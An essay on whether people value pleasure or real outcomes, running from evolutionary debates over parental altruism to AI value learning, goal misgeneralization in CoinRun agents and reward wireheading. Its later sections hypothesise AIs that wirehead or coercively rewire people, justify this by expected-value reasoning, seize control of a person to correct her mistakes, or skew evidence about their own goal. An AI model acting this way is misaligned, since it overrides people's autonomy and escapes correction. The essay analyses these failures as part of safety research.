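Sweetness was once a fairly reliable sign of calories, and sex was the only way to have children. Both usually went along with reproductive success, so they served as proxies for it. Saccharin now supplies sweetness without calories, and contraception allows sex without children. People happily use both, so they do not pursue genetic fitness, as hedonists and their opponents agree.

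It is tempting to go on to say that if people don't want what evolution selected for, they must want the pleasure that evolution used to get it. But food, sweetness and pleasure were all proxies for fitness, and the failure to pursue fitness leaves open which of them people want. Four offers would separate them:

| Offer | Nourishment | Sweet taste | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ripe apple | Yes | Yes | Yes |
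| A drink with saccharin | No | Yes | Yes |
| A feeding tube | Yes | No | No |
| A wire in the brain | No | No | Yes |

A person who likes diet drinks shows that they want something besides calories. They might still refuse wireheading because they like the taste of things.

Contraception is just as ambiguous. A couple who use it do not want to conceive at the time, but they may want pleasure or closeness to each other, and closeness is a fact about the world, not just a feeling.

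Pleasure evolved to get animals fed, but inferring from this that they really want to be fed is the opposite mistake, because how a feeling helped animals survive does not establish what they want.

### Sober and Wilson on parents

In *Unto Others* (1998), Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson argue from the case of parents that "natural selection is unlikely to have given us purely egoistic motives". In *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* (2006), Stich reconstructs their argument step by step and then criticises it.

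He first separates two meanings of altruism. Behaviour is altruistic in the evolutionary sense if it lowers an organism's own inclusive fitness and raises another's. This doesn't require a mind, so even a plant's behaviour can qualify. Behaviour is altruistic in the psychological sense if it comes from a desire for someone else's well-being for its own sake. A father who feeds his daughter because he wants her to be healthy is usually altruistic only in the second sense, since feeding her helps to spread his genes. Sober and Wilson chose parental care because selection almost certainly shaped it, however sacrifice for strangers evolved.

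Sober and Wilson consider three kinds of parent that selection could have produced. Parents might want their children to do well for its own sake. They might want only pleasure and the absence of pain, but feel good when their children do well and bad when they do not. Or they might have both motives, which is the mixed view applied to parents. Sober and Wilson think this third kind is the most likely. It seems to them that none of the three would be harder for evolution to produce or would use more energy. But they think the parent who wants only pleasure would be less reliable, because her care depends on an extra link between how her children are doing and how she feels.

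Suppose a parent notices 90% of her child's needs. If she wants the child to do well, noticing a need is enough to make her help, so she helps 90% of the time. If she wants only to feel good, noticing must also make her feel bad enough to act. If it does so 90% of the time, she helps in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. Out of 100 needs, she leaves 19 unmet instead of 10, and any one of those could be a fatal illness.

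The feeling must also have the right strength. Sober and Wilson point out that the pleasure of seeing one's children do well has to exceed the pleasure of eating chocolate ice cream, and that arranging this may take "tricky engineering".

### What Stich makes of the extra link

Stich replies that selection has often built such links anyway. People could have had a direct desire to protect themselves whenever they believed they were in danger. Instead they have fear, which sometimes fails to appear but works well enough that a tiger on the path frightens people far more than the thought of a stubbed toe. Sober and Wilson would need to explain why parental care should be different.

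The comparison with fear does not support hedonism, however, because an emotion can help produce a desire without being what the desire is for. Fear may make a man want to get away from the tiger without making him want to get rid of the fear. If someone offered him a pill that would calm him but leave the tiger where it was, he would still run. A hedonist will reply that being eaten is unpleasant too.

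Stich also passes on a point from the philosopher Edouard Machery. A parent who wants her child's welfare for its own sake wants other things as well, and something has to make the first desire strong enough to win. If the others win 10% of the time, she is no more reliable than the hedonist:

| Parent | Acts, once she has noticed | Helps overall |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the child to do well, and always acts on it | 100% | 90% |
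| Wants only to feel good | 90% | 81% |
| Wants the child to do well, but is sometimes distracted | 90% | 81% |
| Has both motives, each working 90% of the time | 99% | 89% |

The last row illustrates another of Sober and Wilson's arguments, that two independent motives are safer than one. If each fails 10% of the time, both fail only 1% of the time. Stich agrees that backups improve reliability but points out that they also have disadvantages, and that natural selection often doesn't produce them. People have only one heart and one liver, for example. Nobody has shown that the benefits of a second motive for looking after children would have outweighed the disadvantages.

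### Parents who learn that helping does not help

Stich takes a fourth argument more seriously. A hedonist parent helps her child because she believes helping will make her feel better, and experience could change that belief. After a month of nights with a baby who cries whatever she does, she may conclude that going to him brings her no relief. If relief were all she wanted, she should then stop going, as she would stop taking a painkiller that did not work. Sober and Wilson say her care would be sure to continue only if she were "trapped by an unalterable illusion".

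Stich thinks they move a little too fast, because what a parent learns when helping brings no relief depends on what she blames. If she decides that she fed a baby who was really cold, she will fetch a blanket next time and still believe that helping brings relief. But he accepts that she could lose this belief, and that this is a greater danger than sometimes failing to feel distress, because she would then stop looking after the child altogether rather than miss some of its needs.

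Stich answers that some belief-like states are too "sticky" for evidence to shift. On Noam Chomsky's account of language, speakers follow grammatical rules they cannot inspect, and a speaker with a completely wrong theory of those rules still talks as before. The psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke think that children are born with assumptions about physical objects, and that these still influence people who have since learned better. If "I will feel bad unless I help my child" were a state of that kind, no number of bad nights would remove it. The hedonist parent would then be as dependable as the one who wants her child to do well. Stich claims only that Sober and Wilson have not ruled this out, not that parents are like this.

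A parent like Stich's would also challenge the usual interpretation of refusing the wire. She could sincerely say that the current would keep her blissfully happy while a stranger neglected her son. If the sticky state still governed her choices, she would refuse the current to avoid feeling bad, even though she knew it wouldn't make her feel bad. Her refusal would look exactly like love for her son. It would also be a counterexample to the first step of Nozick's argument, that people who wanted only pleasant experience would accept a machine they expected to provide it.

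Hedonists can use this explanation only where natural selection would have favored such a stubborn belief. Children are a plausible case, but it is hard to see why anyone would have inherited an unshakeable belief that forged parish registers will make her miserable. And a mother is a hedonist only in a rather thin sense if no evidence could persuade her to trade her son's welfare for pleasure. Stich counts her desire to help him as instrumental because she has it only through her belief that helping him will bring her pleasure. To confirm that, an experimenter would have to remove the belief and see whether the desire disappeared too.

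Schulz's *Sober & Wilson’s evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism* (2011) takes up Stich's challenges and reassesses the whole evolutionary case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, most arguments in this area have tried to show that evolution makes psychological altruism unlikely. This exchange should not strengthen those arguments. Nothing in Stich's replies suggests that a parent who wants her child to do well for its own sake would leave fewer grandchildren than a hedonist, and her psychology is simpler because it needs no stubborn false belief.

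### When feeling and outcome separated

Sober and Wilson's argument is about accidental failures of the link between a feeling and the outcome it tracks. Selection could also have acted on cases in which an ancestor had a real choice between the two.

Such cases need not have been common to affect natural selection. A rule of thumb in population genetics is that chance outweighs any disadvantage smaller than about 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of breeding individuals. Geneticists often put that number at about 10,000 for much of human prehistory, which gives a threshold of 0.005%. Suppose one person in a hundred faced a choice of this kind, and following the feeling reduced their number of descendants by 1%. The disadvantage would be 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%, twice the threshold.

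Selection could respond to pleasant feelings that come without the outcomes they track by making people care about the outcomes themselves. But it could also leave people's motives alone and make those feelings weaker or less pleasant.

Daydreaming, the most familiar case, creates very little selection pressure to prefer reality as long as fantasies stay faint. A forager who was content with imagining a feast would starve, but an imagined meal gives little of the pleasure of a real one, and the hunger soon returns. Even a forager who wanted only pleasure would therefore get up and look for food.

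A parent's response to a crying baby is harder for the hedonist to explain. A parent who wanted only relief from the noise could walk out of earshot on any night, at serious risk to the child. A hedonist parent would stay only if her distress depended on what she believed about the baby rather than on what she heard, so that leaving would not end it. She could then escape the distress only by persuading herself that the baby was fine. Selection would tend to remove parents who did that easily. Some of the remaining parents might have been bad at fooling themselves, but others might have cared whether they were fooled, which is a preference for reality, at least about their own children.

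Intoxicating plants and fermented fruit were the closest ancestral equivalents to wireheading. Someone who is drunk finds less food and is easier for a leopard to catch, so pursuing the feeling could be dangerous. How often this happened is largely guesswork, because eating a few leaves or some rotten fruit leaves little trace after a hundred thousand years. Simple defences could also evolve. A bitter taste puts people off many poisonous plants, and vomiting gets rid of some of what they swallow. Neither defence requires people to care whether their pleasure comes from something real. Wild plants were presumably much weaker than purified drugs, so ancestors who resisted them may have had no protection against anything like heroin.

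Sex without conception was certainly common, since most sex does not lead to pregnancy. But the couple still had each other and missed only a contribution to their genetic fitness, a concept neither of them had, so it cannot show whether they valued the pleasure or the partner. Masturbation is a better comparison because it gives some of the pleasure without the partner. It probably reduced the number of descendants only slightly, so selection against it would have been weak. The fact that people still look for partners does not show which they value, because a partner usually offers more pleasure as well as company.

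Dying for kin is the reverse case, because it achieves an outcome that the person who dies won't be there to feel. Suppose a mother can pull her three children out of a river but will drown doing it. Each child carries half her genes, so the rescue saves 1.5 sets (3 × ½) and loses one, and selection can favour it. As with Butler's man who runs to ruin for a friend, the feeling rule can explain her choice only if she expects more misery than happiness in a life without her children, or if her horror on the bank outweighs any thought of later years. Sacrifice doesn't always need such a motive. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, and it is doubtful that the bee has any wishes for the hive.

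Together, these cases make it plausible that selection favoured people who cared about their close relatives for their own sake. There is much weaker evidence that it favoured a general preference for reality.

### Whether evolution did the learning

The reader who argued with Byrnes about the red button credited evolution with people's reluctance to wirehead. This explanation has some merit. Nobody can learn from a mistake that kills them, so whatever protects people from such mistakes must be inherited. Wireheading is nearly that kind of mistake, since anyone who tries it may lose the desire to stop.

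Our ancestors never had the chance to wirehead, so selection could not have directly favored refusing it. Selection would have had to favor caring about outcomes over feelings in ordinary situations, such as those involving crying babies or fermented fruit, and that attitude would then have had to extend to electrodes that simulate experiences. Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* raises another difficulty. It argues that people don't pursue inclusive fitness because the concept was too abstract for evolution to build into a brain as a goal. If so, the distinction between the real world and a perfect imitation of it may also have been too abstract.

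People may refuse the experience machine even if they have not inherited an attitude to reality. A man who has inherited an attachment to his son can refuse simply because the machine would not keep his son well. His reluctance should then weaken as his attachments go, whereas an inherited dislike of unreality should persist. About a third of Weijers's online workers still refused in a scenario where their families had gone into machines of their own. This fits an inherited dislike of unreality, but they may have had other attachments or just been cautious.

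### Does an evolutionary origin undermine a value?

People sometimes lose confidence in a value when they learn where it came from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain why with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. A woman believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that someone gave her a pill to make her believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but she no longer has any reason to hold it. In evolutionary debunking arguments, selection plays the role of the pill. The argument is that selection shaped a value but does not track the truth about what is valuable, so the value is unjustified.

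An argument of this kind cannot refute the outcome view as a claim about what moves people. The woman who took the pill really does believe that baobabs are native to Australia, and a woman who wants her missing brother to be safe really does want that, whatever caused the desire. Debunking is relevant to whether she would endorse the desire on reflection, and to what is good for her.

A hedonist might argue that ancestors who didn't mind being deceived about their children lost more of them, so people would have come to think that contact with reality matters whether or not it does. By the same reasoning, ancestors who enjoyed food and warmth and hated being burned left more descendants than those who were indifferent, so people would think pleasure good and pain bad whether or not they are. A hedonist who uses the first argument needs a reason to reject the second. The usual reason is that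 people know directly, by introspection, that pleasure is good, but Kraut and others dispute this.

On another view, similar to Silverstein's, a safe machine would make the preference for reality outdated, just as supermarkets have made a sweet tooth outdated. But pleasure also evolved because it was useful, and few people stop enjoying sex with contraception when they learn why sexual desire evolved.

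Dale and Saad distinguish local debunking arguments, which challenge particular values, from global ones, which challenge all values of some kind. Their local example is de Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument that evolution undermines egoistic values but not impartial benevolence. If that argument is right, it weakens the feeling rule most, because the rule counts only the chooser's own feelings. It does not undermine de Lazari-Radek and Singer's own hedonistic utilitarianism.

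The best-known global debunking argument comes from the philosopher Sharon Street. She holds that natural selection has influenced all our values, and that we have no reason to think knowing the truth about value would have helped anyone reproduce. Her argument casts equal doubt on the value of pleasure and the value of contact with reality. Dale and Saad consider global arguments the least plausible kind, since rejecting such an argument may be more sensible than giving up so much of what one believes. They also call the standing of debunking arguments in general extremely controversial.

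Even a successful debunking argument only lowers confidence that contact with reality matters, which may not change the decision. Suppose a woman thinks that such contact, if it matters at all, is worth 60 units of pleasure to her, and the machine offers her 10 extra units. If she is 80% sure that it matters, its expected value is 0.8 × 60 = 48, and she refuses. If debunking cuts her confidence to 20%, the expected value is 12, and she still refuses. She should accept only when her confidence falls below one in six. The calculation assumes that she can measure both goods on one scale, and Dale and Saad note that such comparisons between theories of value pose a problem for this way of deciding. It also assumes that debunking doesn't change her confidence in the value of pleasure.

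Dale and Saad are mainly concerned with AI alignment. People may well want an AI system to take account of where their preferences came from, but the system could also change its values in response to a bad debunking argument. An AI that dismissed the preference for reality as an evolutionary leftover, without applying the same argument to pleasure, might conclude that it should wirehead everyone.

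Debunking works differently if what is valuable depends on people's attitudes. Tracing the history of etiquette can't show that its rules are mistaken, because they can only be right or wrong about what people accept. On one view of this kind, a value is correct if it would survive reflection by someone with full information, including information about how it evolved. Dale and Saad suggest that the belief that wasting food is always wrong might not survive. A dislike of electrodes might not survive either, if it turned out to be a general fear of having things put into one's body. A father's concern for his daughter seems much more likely to survive.

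## How an observer can misread human values from a narrow sample

After his story about the stamp-collecting robot, Soares tells another in which equally naive philosophers come across humans. For the first few weeks, the humans eat good food, have sex and earn money to spend on later pleasures, so the philosophers conclude that humans maximise pleasure. Then one human gives a lot of money to charity, and the philosophers decide that the pleasure of giving must have outweighed the pleasure of spending. When a mother jumps in front of a car to save her child, one philosopher begins to explain that the "micro-pleasure" of choosing to jump must have outweighed everything else.

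The philosophers' conclusion after a few weeks is hasty, because people who wanted particular things in the world would also have eaten, had sex and earned money. Their explanation of the mother's behaviour is no better than "stampyness", because it would have fitted just as well if she had stayed on the pavement. An AI that learns what people want by watching them could make the same mistakes and then act on them.

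### A thousand choices and one refusal

Some invented numbers show how little those first few weeks can teach. Suppose an AI starts out thinking that the outcome view and the hedonist view are equally likely to be true of people. Each time it sees a choice, it updates by Bayes's rule:

new odds = old odds × P(choice | outcome view) / P(choice | hedonist view)

The AI watches a thousand ordinary choices, such as a man buying lunch or a woman phoning her sister. If each choice is equally likely under both views, none of them changes the odds. The AI still gives the outcome view a probability of 50%, and watching a million such choices wouldn't change that.

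Suppose an AI gives even odds to the hedonist view, that people value only pleasant brain states, and the outcome view, that they value the outcomes those states track. It then sees someone refuse an experience machine. If a refusal is 80% likely under the outcome view and 20% likely under the hedonist view, the AI's confidence in the outcome view rises to 80%. But the 20% is a guess about how hedonists behave, and many of Weijers's students refused because they did not trust the machine. If distrust would make hedonists refuse 60% of the time, the same refusal raises the AI's confidence only to 57%.

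| What the AI sees | Probability under the outcome view | Probability under the hedonist view | Confidence in the outcome view, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand ordinary choices | Same | Same | 50% |
| A refusal, if hedonists mostly trust the machine | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| A refusal, if hedonists often distrust it | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| A refusal, if hedonists distrust it still more | 80% | 80% | 50% |

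Collecting more refusals does not necessarily help. If hedonists would refuse the machine as often as everyone else, even ten thousand refusals provide no evidence about whether people are hedonists. The AI would do better to find out why people refuse, or to offer a machine they trust.

The AI could also go wrong by not considering the right hypothesis. Suppose the mixed view is true of a woman who refuses six machines that offer a little extra pleasure and accepts four that offer a great deal. With the probabilities of 80% and 20%, each refusal multiplies the odds of the outcome view by 4 and each acceptance divides them by 4, so the odds end at 16 to 1. The AI then assigns the outcome view a probability of 94% and predicts that she will refuse the next very pleasant machine, when she will probably accept it.

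### Many goals behind the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, which scores how good each situation or action is, from observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions would make a given pattern of behaviour optimal, and found a great many. One of them assigns zero reward to everything, which makes all behaviour equally good. To choose among the rest, Ng and Russell suggest a function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. They call this a heuristic, and it may well pick the wrong function.

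Suppose a man walks home every evening, sometimes through the park. One reward function gives him 5 points for getting home. Another also gives him 8 points for entering the park and takes away 8 for leaving it. Both functions give him a total of 5 on either route, so an observer with a record of every walk could not choose between them. The totals differ only if something keeps him in the park. An AI that relied on the second function might lock the gates behind him, because he would score 8 by staying in the park and only 5 by going home.

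*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general result that an expert's behaviour alone determines the reward function only up to adjustments that depend on the expert's state. Researchers could often ignore this ambiguity because, as *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) explains, every reward function that fits the data serves equally well in many applications. The ambiguity became a problem when researchers used a learned reward function for something else, such as guiding behaviour in a new environment.

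Everything a father has done so far could fit both a function that rewards him for his daughter's health and one that rewards him for his gladness about it. The two functions could still lead to different predictions about whether he would accept a wire in his brain that produced the gladness directly, since that would be a very new environment.

### Telling values from mistakes

The man walking home at least chooses well by his own standards. Real people forget things, misjudge risks and give in to temptation, so an observer has to work out both what they want and how badly they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call everything that turns a person's goals into actions, including her biases, her "planner". They prove that any behaviour fits any goal if the observer may choose the planner freely. For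 example, four explanations fit a woman who refuses the experience machine:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Contact with reality | Sensibly |
| Only pleasure | Sensibly, except that machines frighten her |
| To lose contact with reality | She always picks what is worst by her own standards |
| Nothing at all | By reflex |

More observation cannot settle what a person values, because Armstrong and Mindermann's proof holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

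Most people would reject the last two explanations as absurd, but a preference for simple explanations does not rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, "she wants reality and chooses well" is about as simple as "she wants the opposite and chooses as badly as she can", because a programmer can turn the first into the second by adding two minus signs. The reflex explanation is probably simpler than any sensible one, because it contains little beyond the information that every explanation needs to reproduce her behaviour.

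A sensible explanation needs a lot of detail, because it has to specify which of a person's choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support this point with examples rather than a proof. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since for any explanation, someone could design a language in which it was the shortest.

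People nevertheless often agree when they judge each other's motives. A woman whose brother misses his train does not wonder whether he wanted to miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that an AI would also need some because it could not learn them from observation alone.

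The assumptions designers make about human choices could determine what an AI concludes about wireheading. If they assume that anyone who turns down bliss must be confused, the AI will count every refusal as an error. But if they assume that people always do what they most want, the AI will treat a heroin injection as proof that the user values heroin above her job and her children.

### Values that no choice reveals

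Some values never affect what a person does. Wentworth points out in *The Pointers Problem* that he values the happiness of people he will never meet, although his choices presumably reveal nothing about how much he values it.

Suppose a woman is choosing between two jobs, and she also cares about a distant village that neither job affects. Let *w* be the weight she gives to the village's happiness, which stands at 7 on some scale. If the jobs are worth 20 and 15 to her, her totals are:

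first job: 20 + 7*w*

second job: 15 + 7*w*

The first job is better by 5, whatever the value of *w*. An observer who watched her for a lifetime might never learn whether *w* was 0 or 10, but an AI that could flood the valley to generate electricity for her would need to know which.

This example is one case of what de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls the value generalization problem. People care about far more than they ever get to demonstrate. De Font-Reaulx would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had the chance to show it by running away from one. An AI that only picks the next song on a playlist can work with a small sample of someone's values, but an AI that can change more has to predict more of that person's values.

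De Font-Reaulx notes that if hedonism were true, and people valued everything in exact proportion to its pleasure and pain, an AI could predict their attitudes to new things fairly easily. He thinks that human values look much messier, since people value burgers, freedom of speech, the survival of the tiger and Liverpool scoring a goal. An AI designer may still be tempted to assume hedonism because it is convenient.

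### Errors in both directions

An observer who studied people only in an addiction clinic might conclude that people want drugs more than anything, and perhaps that they want pleasure more than anything. Most people who try heroin do not become addicted, but the observer would rarely see them. The conclusion about pleasure would be wrong even about many of the patients, who crave a drug they no longer much enjoy.

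Timing can mislead an observer as much as location. Anyone who watched Portenoy's patient only while she turned the dial would have missed the times she begged someone to take the stimulator away.

Sometimes an AI creates its own misleading sample. Armstrong and Mindermann describe systems that show people manipulative advertisements and, when people buy the products, naively conclude that the buyers really like them. Electrodes would have the same effect on a much larger scale. If an AI wired people's reward circuits, it would see them press for more current and might take this as confirmation that it had understood them.

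An observer that read only people's stated ideals would make the opposite mistake and underestimate how much they value comfort and pleasure. Wedding vows, obituaries and political speeches mention love, courage and justice far more often than physical comfort. An AI that learned from them might move a retired teacher from her comfortable flat to a cold town where she could do more good, without expecting her to object. The surveys suggest that this error could be large, because many people chose the experience machine for a stranger once it offered him far more pleasure than reality.

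An AI that combined the two samples would have a wider range of evidence, but it would still have to decide how much weight to give each. A man who praises honesty but lies to his boss may value honesty and have lied out of fear, or he may only value being thought honest.

### Agents that learn the wrong goal

AI systems trained by reward can make a similar mistake about their designers' goals. In what researchers call goal misgeneralization, a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that only happened to fit its training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They compare the problem to the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, because in both cases several reward functions fit the same behaviour.

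Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles. Agents received 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. The researchers trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

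The agents had learned to go right, which earned full reward in every training level, so the rewards gave them no reason to prefer the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it much more often. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agents to find coins anywhere.

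Even "go right" does not fully describe what the agents learned. Each agent had one component that chose moves and another that estimated how well things were going. The estimates were highest when the character was touching the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the character reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time, leaving the place with the highest estimates. An observer who looked only at the estimates would have predicted the behaviour wrongly.

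It is also hard to guess which of two goals an agent will learn. In another experiment, agents learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape. But Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their own mazes.

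Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find particular objects, such as a red cross. Some learned one target and others learned two in succession. The researchers then tested each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects, many of which it had never seen. Each agent's choices were orderly enough that Brown and Young could use some of them to score every object, then predict which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

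Agents later trained on a second target still favoured features of the first. When the two targets shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and valued the new features much less, as with blocking in the candy example. An observer would therefore need to know an agent's history as well as its latest training. The same may be true of people, but these agents saw only mazes and coloured shapes on eight-by-eight grids.

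### How rare can the revealing cases be?

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves that training can leave the wrong goal in place if the cases that would expose it are rare. For example, suppose a mouse earns 1 point for finding cheese, which is in the top left corner of the maze in 99% of training levels. A mouse that always runs to that corner loses at most 1 point in the other 1% of levels, so its average loss is at most 0.01. Real training rarely finds the best possible behaviour, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best score, it may well produce the mouse that only wants the corner.

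In the experiments, standard training went wrong in two of the three games until about 10% of the levels distinguished the right goal from the wrong one. In the third game, where the mouse could confuse the cheese with a dish, about 1% was enough.

They also tried having a second program keep choosing levels in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the mouse ignores the cheese, those are levels where the cheese is somewhere else, so the mouse gets more practice at what it does badly. In theory this rules out all serious errors of this kind, but although it usually did better than standard training, it still sometimes failed, especially when the program had to estimate the best possible score instead of calculating it.

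The problem is harder for people studying human values. The designers of the mouse's maze can move the cheese, and they know that the mouse is supposed to want it. Nobody can safely separate a mother's feelings from her child's welfare a thousand times to see which she follows, and there is no known correct answer to check the result against.

### What an AI might do with the wrong answer

An AI that wrongly concluded that people want only good feelings could try to give them those feelings by the shortest route. Armstrong and Mindermann list drug injections and "coercive brain surgery" among the more extreme ways an AI could change people's behaviour and apparent preferences. They describe this as a form of human wireheading. An AI that made the opposite mistake might keep a dying man in severe pain because a clear head would let him finish his book.

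The AI would probably discover the second mistake sooner, because the dying man and everyone who has to watch him can protest. People on a wire would report that they had never been happier. Both the hedonist view and the outcome view predict that report if the wire works, so by wiring people the AI would have destroyed the evidence that could have corrected it.

An AI might override people even if it thought hedonism unlikely. Armstrong and Mindermann give the general argument, which I illustrate here with invented numbers. Suppose a woman would achieve 70 points by her own standards if left alone. The AI could instead rewire her to want only a steady electric current, and supply it. It thinks there is a 1% chance that this new desire would be what she really values. If it is, the result is worth 10,000 points, because the desire is so easy to satisfy. Otherwise the result is worth nothing.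 Rewiring her therefore has an expected value of 100 points, so an AI that maximizes expected value would do it.

expected value of rewiring = 0.01 × 10,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 100

Since 100 is more than 70, the AI rewires her. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that a small chance of an enormous reward justifies believing in God. The designers could block this version by capping every set of values at 100 points, which would reduce the expected value of rewiring to 1 point.

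Even with a cap, the AI would still have an incentive to take control of the woman. She scores 70 out of 100 only because she makes mistakes, and an AI that controlled her could make her pursue her own goals perfectly, which it would count as a 30-point improvement. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their formal account leaves out mental integrity and self-determination, the reasons most people would give for objecting. An AI that aims at exactly the outcomes she wants can therefore still wrong her if it ignores her desire to make her own choices.

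### Getting better evidence

The most direct remedy is to look at choices outside the usual range. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that an observer can identify a person's reward function by seeing them act on the same goals in sufficiently different environments, or with two different degrees of patience. The result assumes a particular model of how people make errors, so it does not resolve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raise. But it explains why one refusal of the experience machine can be more informative than many everyday choices, such as what to eat for lunch. Observers can also learn from bequests, anonymous gifts and decisions to hear bad news, which happen without an experiment.

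An AI can also ask people what they value, and their answers can reveal values that their choices never do, such as the woman's concern for the distant village. But the answers are also flawed, as the surveys about the experience machine showed, and can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. Wentworth adds that asking people to rank an AI's possible actions would work only if they could foresee the consequences. Some actions might involve things they have no concept of. A medieval farmer could not have given a useful answer about genetic engineering, and people today may be no better able to judge a lifetime of wireheading.

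Asking is likely to work better if the AI does it at the right moment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention research on agents that detect when they are in an unfamiliar situation and accept a small penalty to consult an expert. Such an agent would still need someone to ask who understood the question, and it would have to recognise that the situation was unfamiliar. The CoinRun agents showed no sign of noticing that the coin had moved. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a different approach, in which an agent kept learning in the new levels without further information about reward and learned to go for the coin.

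Evidence from inside the brain could help where behaviour is ambiguous. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds the last two tens, and she matches his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and have judged from his confident play that he holds the tens. Her move is the same in both cases, but if Alice were a program, an engineer could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner.

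The engineer can do this only if the labels in the program mean what they seem to mean, and brains have no labels. Suppose a scanner finds activity in a woman's reward circuits when she thinks about her friend's recovery. She could be aiming at that activity, or it could be a by-product of aiming at the recovery. To tell which, a researcher would have to follow her planning and see whether she stops caring about her friend's treatment once she expects to feel happy without it.

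### Inferring some values from others

De Font-Reaulx thinks researchers have made the value generalization problem look harder than it is. They usually represent what a person wants as a list of outcomes with a number for each, which leaves out why she wants them. Someone who knows her reasons can predict her attitude to things she has never encountered. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is sure the cousin would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, because the cousin presumably wants to stay healthy.

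In de Font-Reaulx's main example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination. A crude observer might decide that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. A better one would reason that she wants to avoid flu and believes the vaccine will help. De Font-Reaulx gives a formula for this, which in simplified form is:

value of an outcome = its value in itself + the difference it makes to other things the person values

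Suppose that catching flu is worth −50 to Miriam, and that the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 8%. Without it she expects 0.20 × −50 = −10, and with it 0.08 × −50 = −4, so the vaccine is worth 6 to her. If she learned that she was already immune, the vaccine would be worth nothing to her. An observer who understood this could also predict that she would welcome a nasal spray that worked equally well.

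This method would probably spare an AI many foolish mistakes. The AI could work out that people would hate a catastrophe nobody has experienced, because it would destroy so much of what they are known to want. The method is less helpful for choosing between the hedonist view and the outcome view, because the two agree about most of the structure and disagree about where it ends. A hedonist would say that Miriam wants to avoid flu because flu is unpleasant. De Font-Reaulx himself quotes a passage in which David Hume traces a man's reasons for exercising back to his hatred of pain, where they stop.

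The structure still suggests a test. If a father values his daughter's health only for the gladness it brings him, the formula implies that her health should be worth nothing to him once a wire guarantees that gladness. Before attaching any wires, an AI could ask him about that case or look for similar cases that occur naturally.

De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do when a person's reasons include a false belief. A man may want to smoke only because he thinks it hardly affects his health. The AI could give him what he asks for or what he would ask for if he knew better. The same problem arises when someone accepts a wire because she wrongly believes it will leave her free to look after her children.

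### Acting before the evidence is in

An AI may have to act while it is still unsure what people value. Suppose it is 80% confident in the hedonist view. Compared with an ordinary good life, wireheading everyone would gain 10 points if hedonism is true and lose 100 if it is false:

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12

On these invented figures, the AI should leave people alone until it is at least 91% confident, because the possible loss is so much larger than the possible gain. For the same reason, it should prefer small steps that people can undo. Putting one volunteer on the wire for a week risks far less than permanently changing everybody, provided someone else enforces the end date, since the volunteer may not want to stop.

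Caution of this kind fails if the AI can manipulate its own confidence. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that treat reward as evidence of what someone wants. They compare an agent that pursues reward to a person who would enter Nozick's machine, and an agent that pursues states of the world to a person who would refuse. An agent that is still learning what to pursue can fall between the two, and may have an incentive to alter the evidence so that it points to an easier goal.

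The proposed solution is to forbid any action that the agent expects to shift its beliefs about the true goal in a particular direction. For example, opening a fridge can reveal whether there is milk inside, but deciding to open it should not make milk any more likely. Someone who opens the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of her eyes breaks the rule, because she can expect to see milk whether or not there is any.

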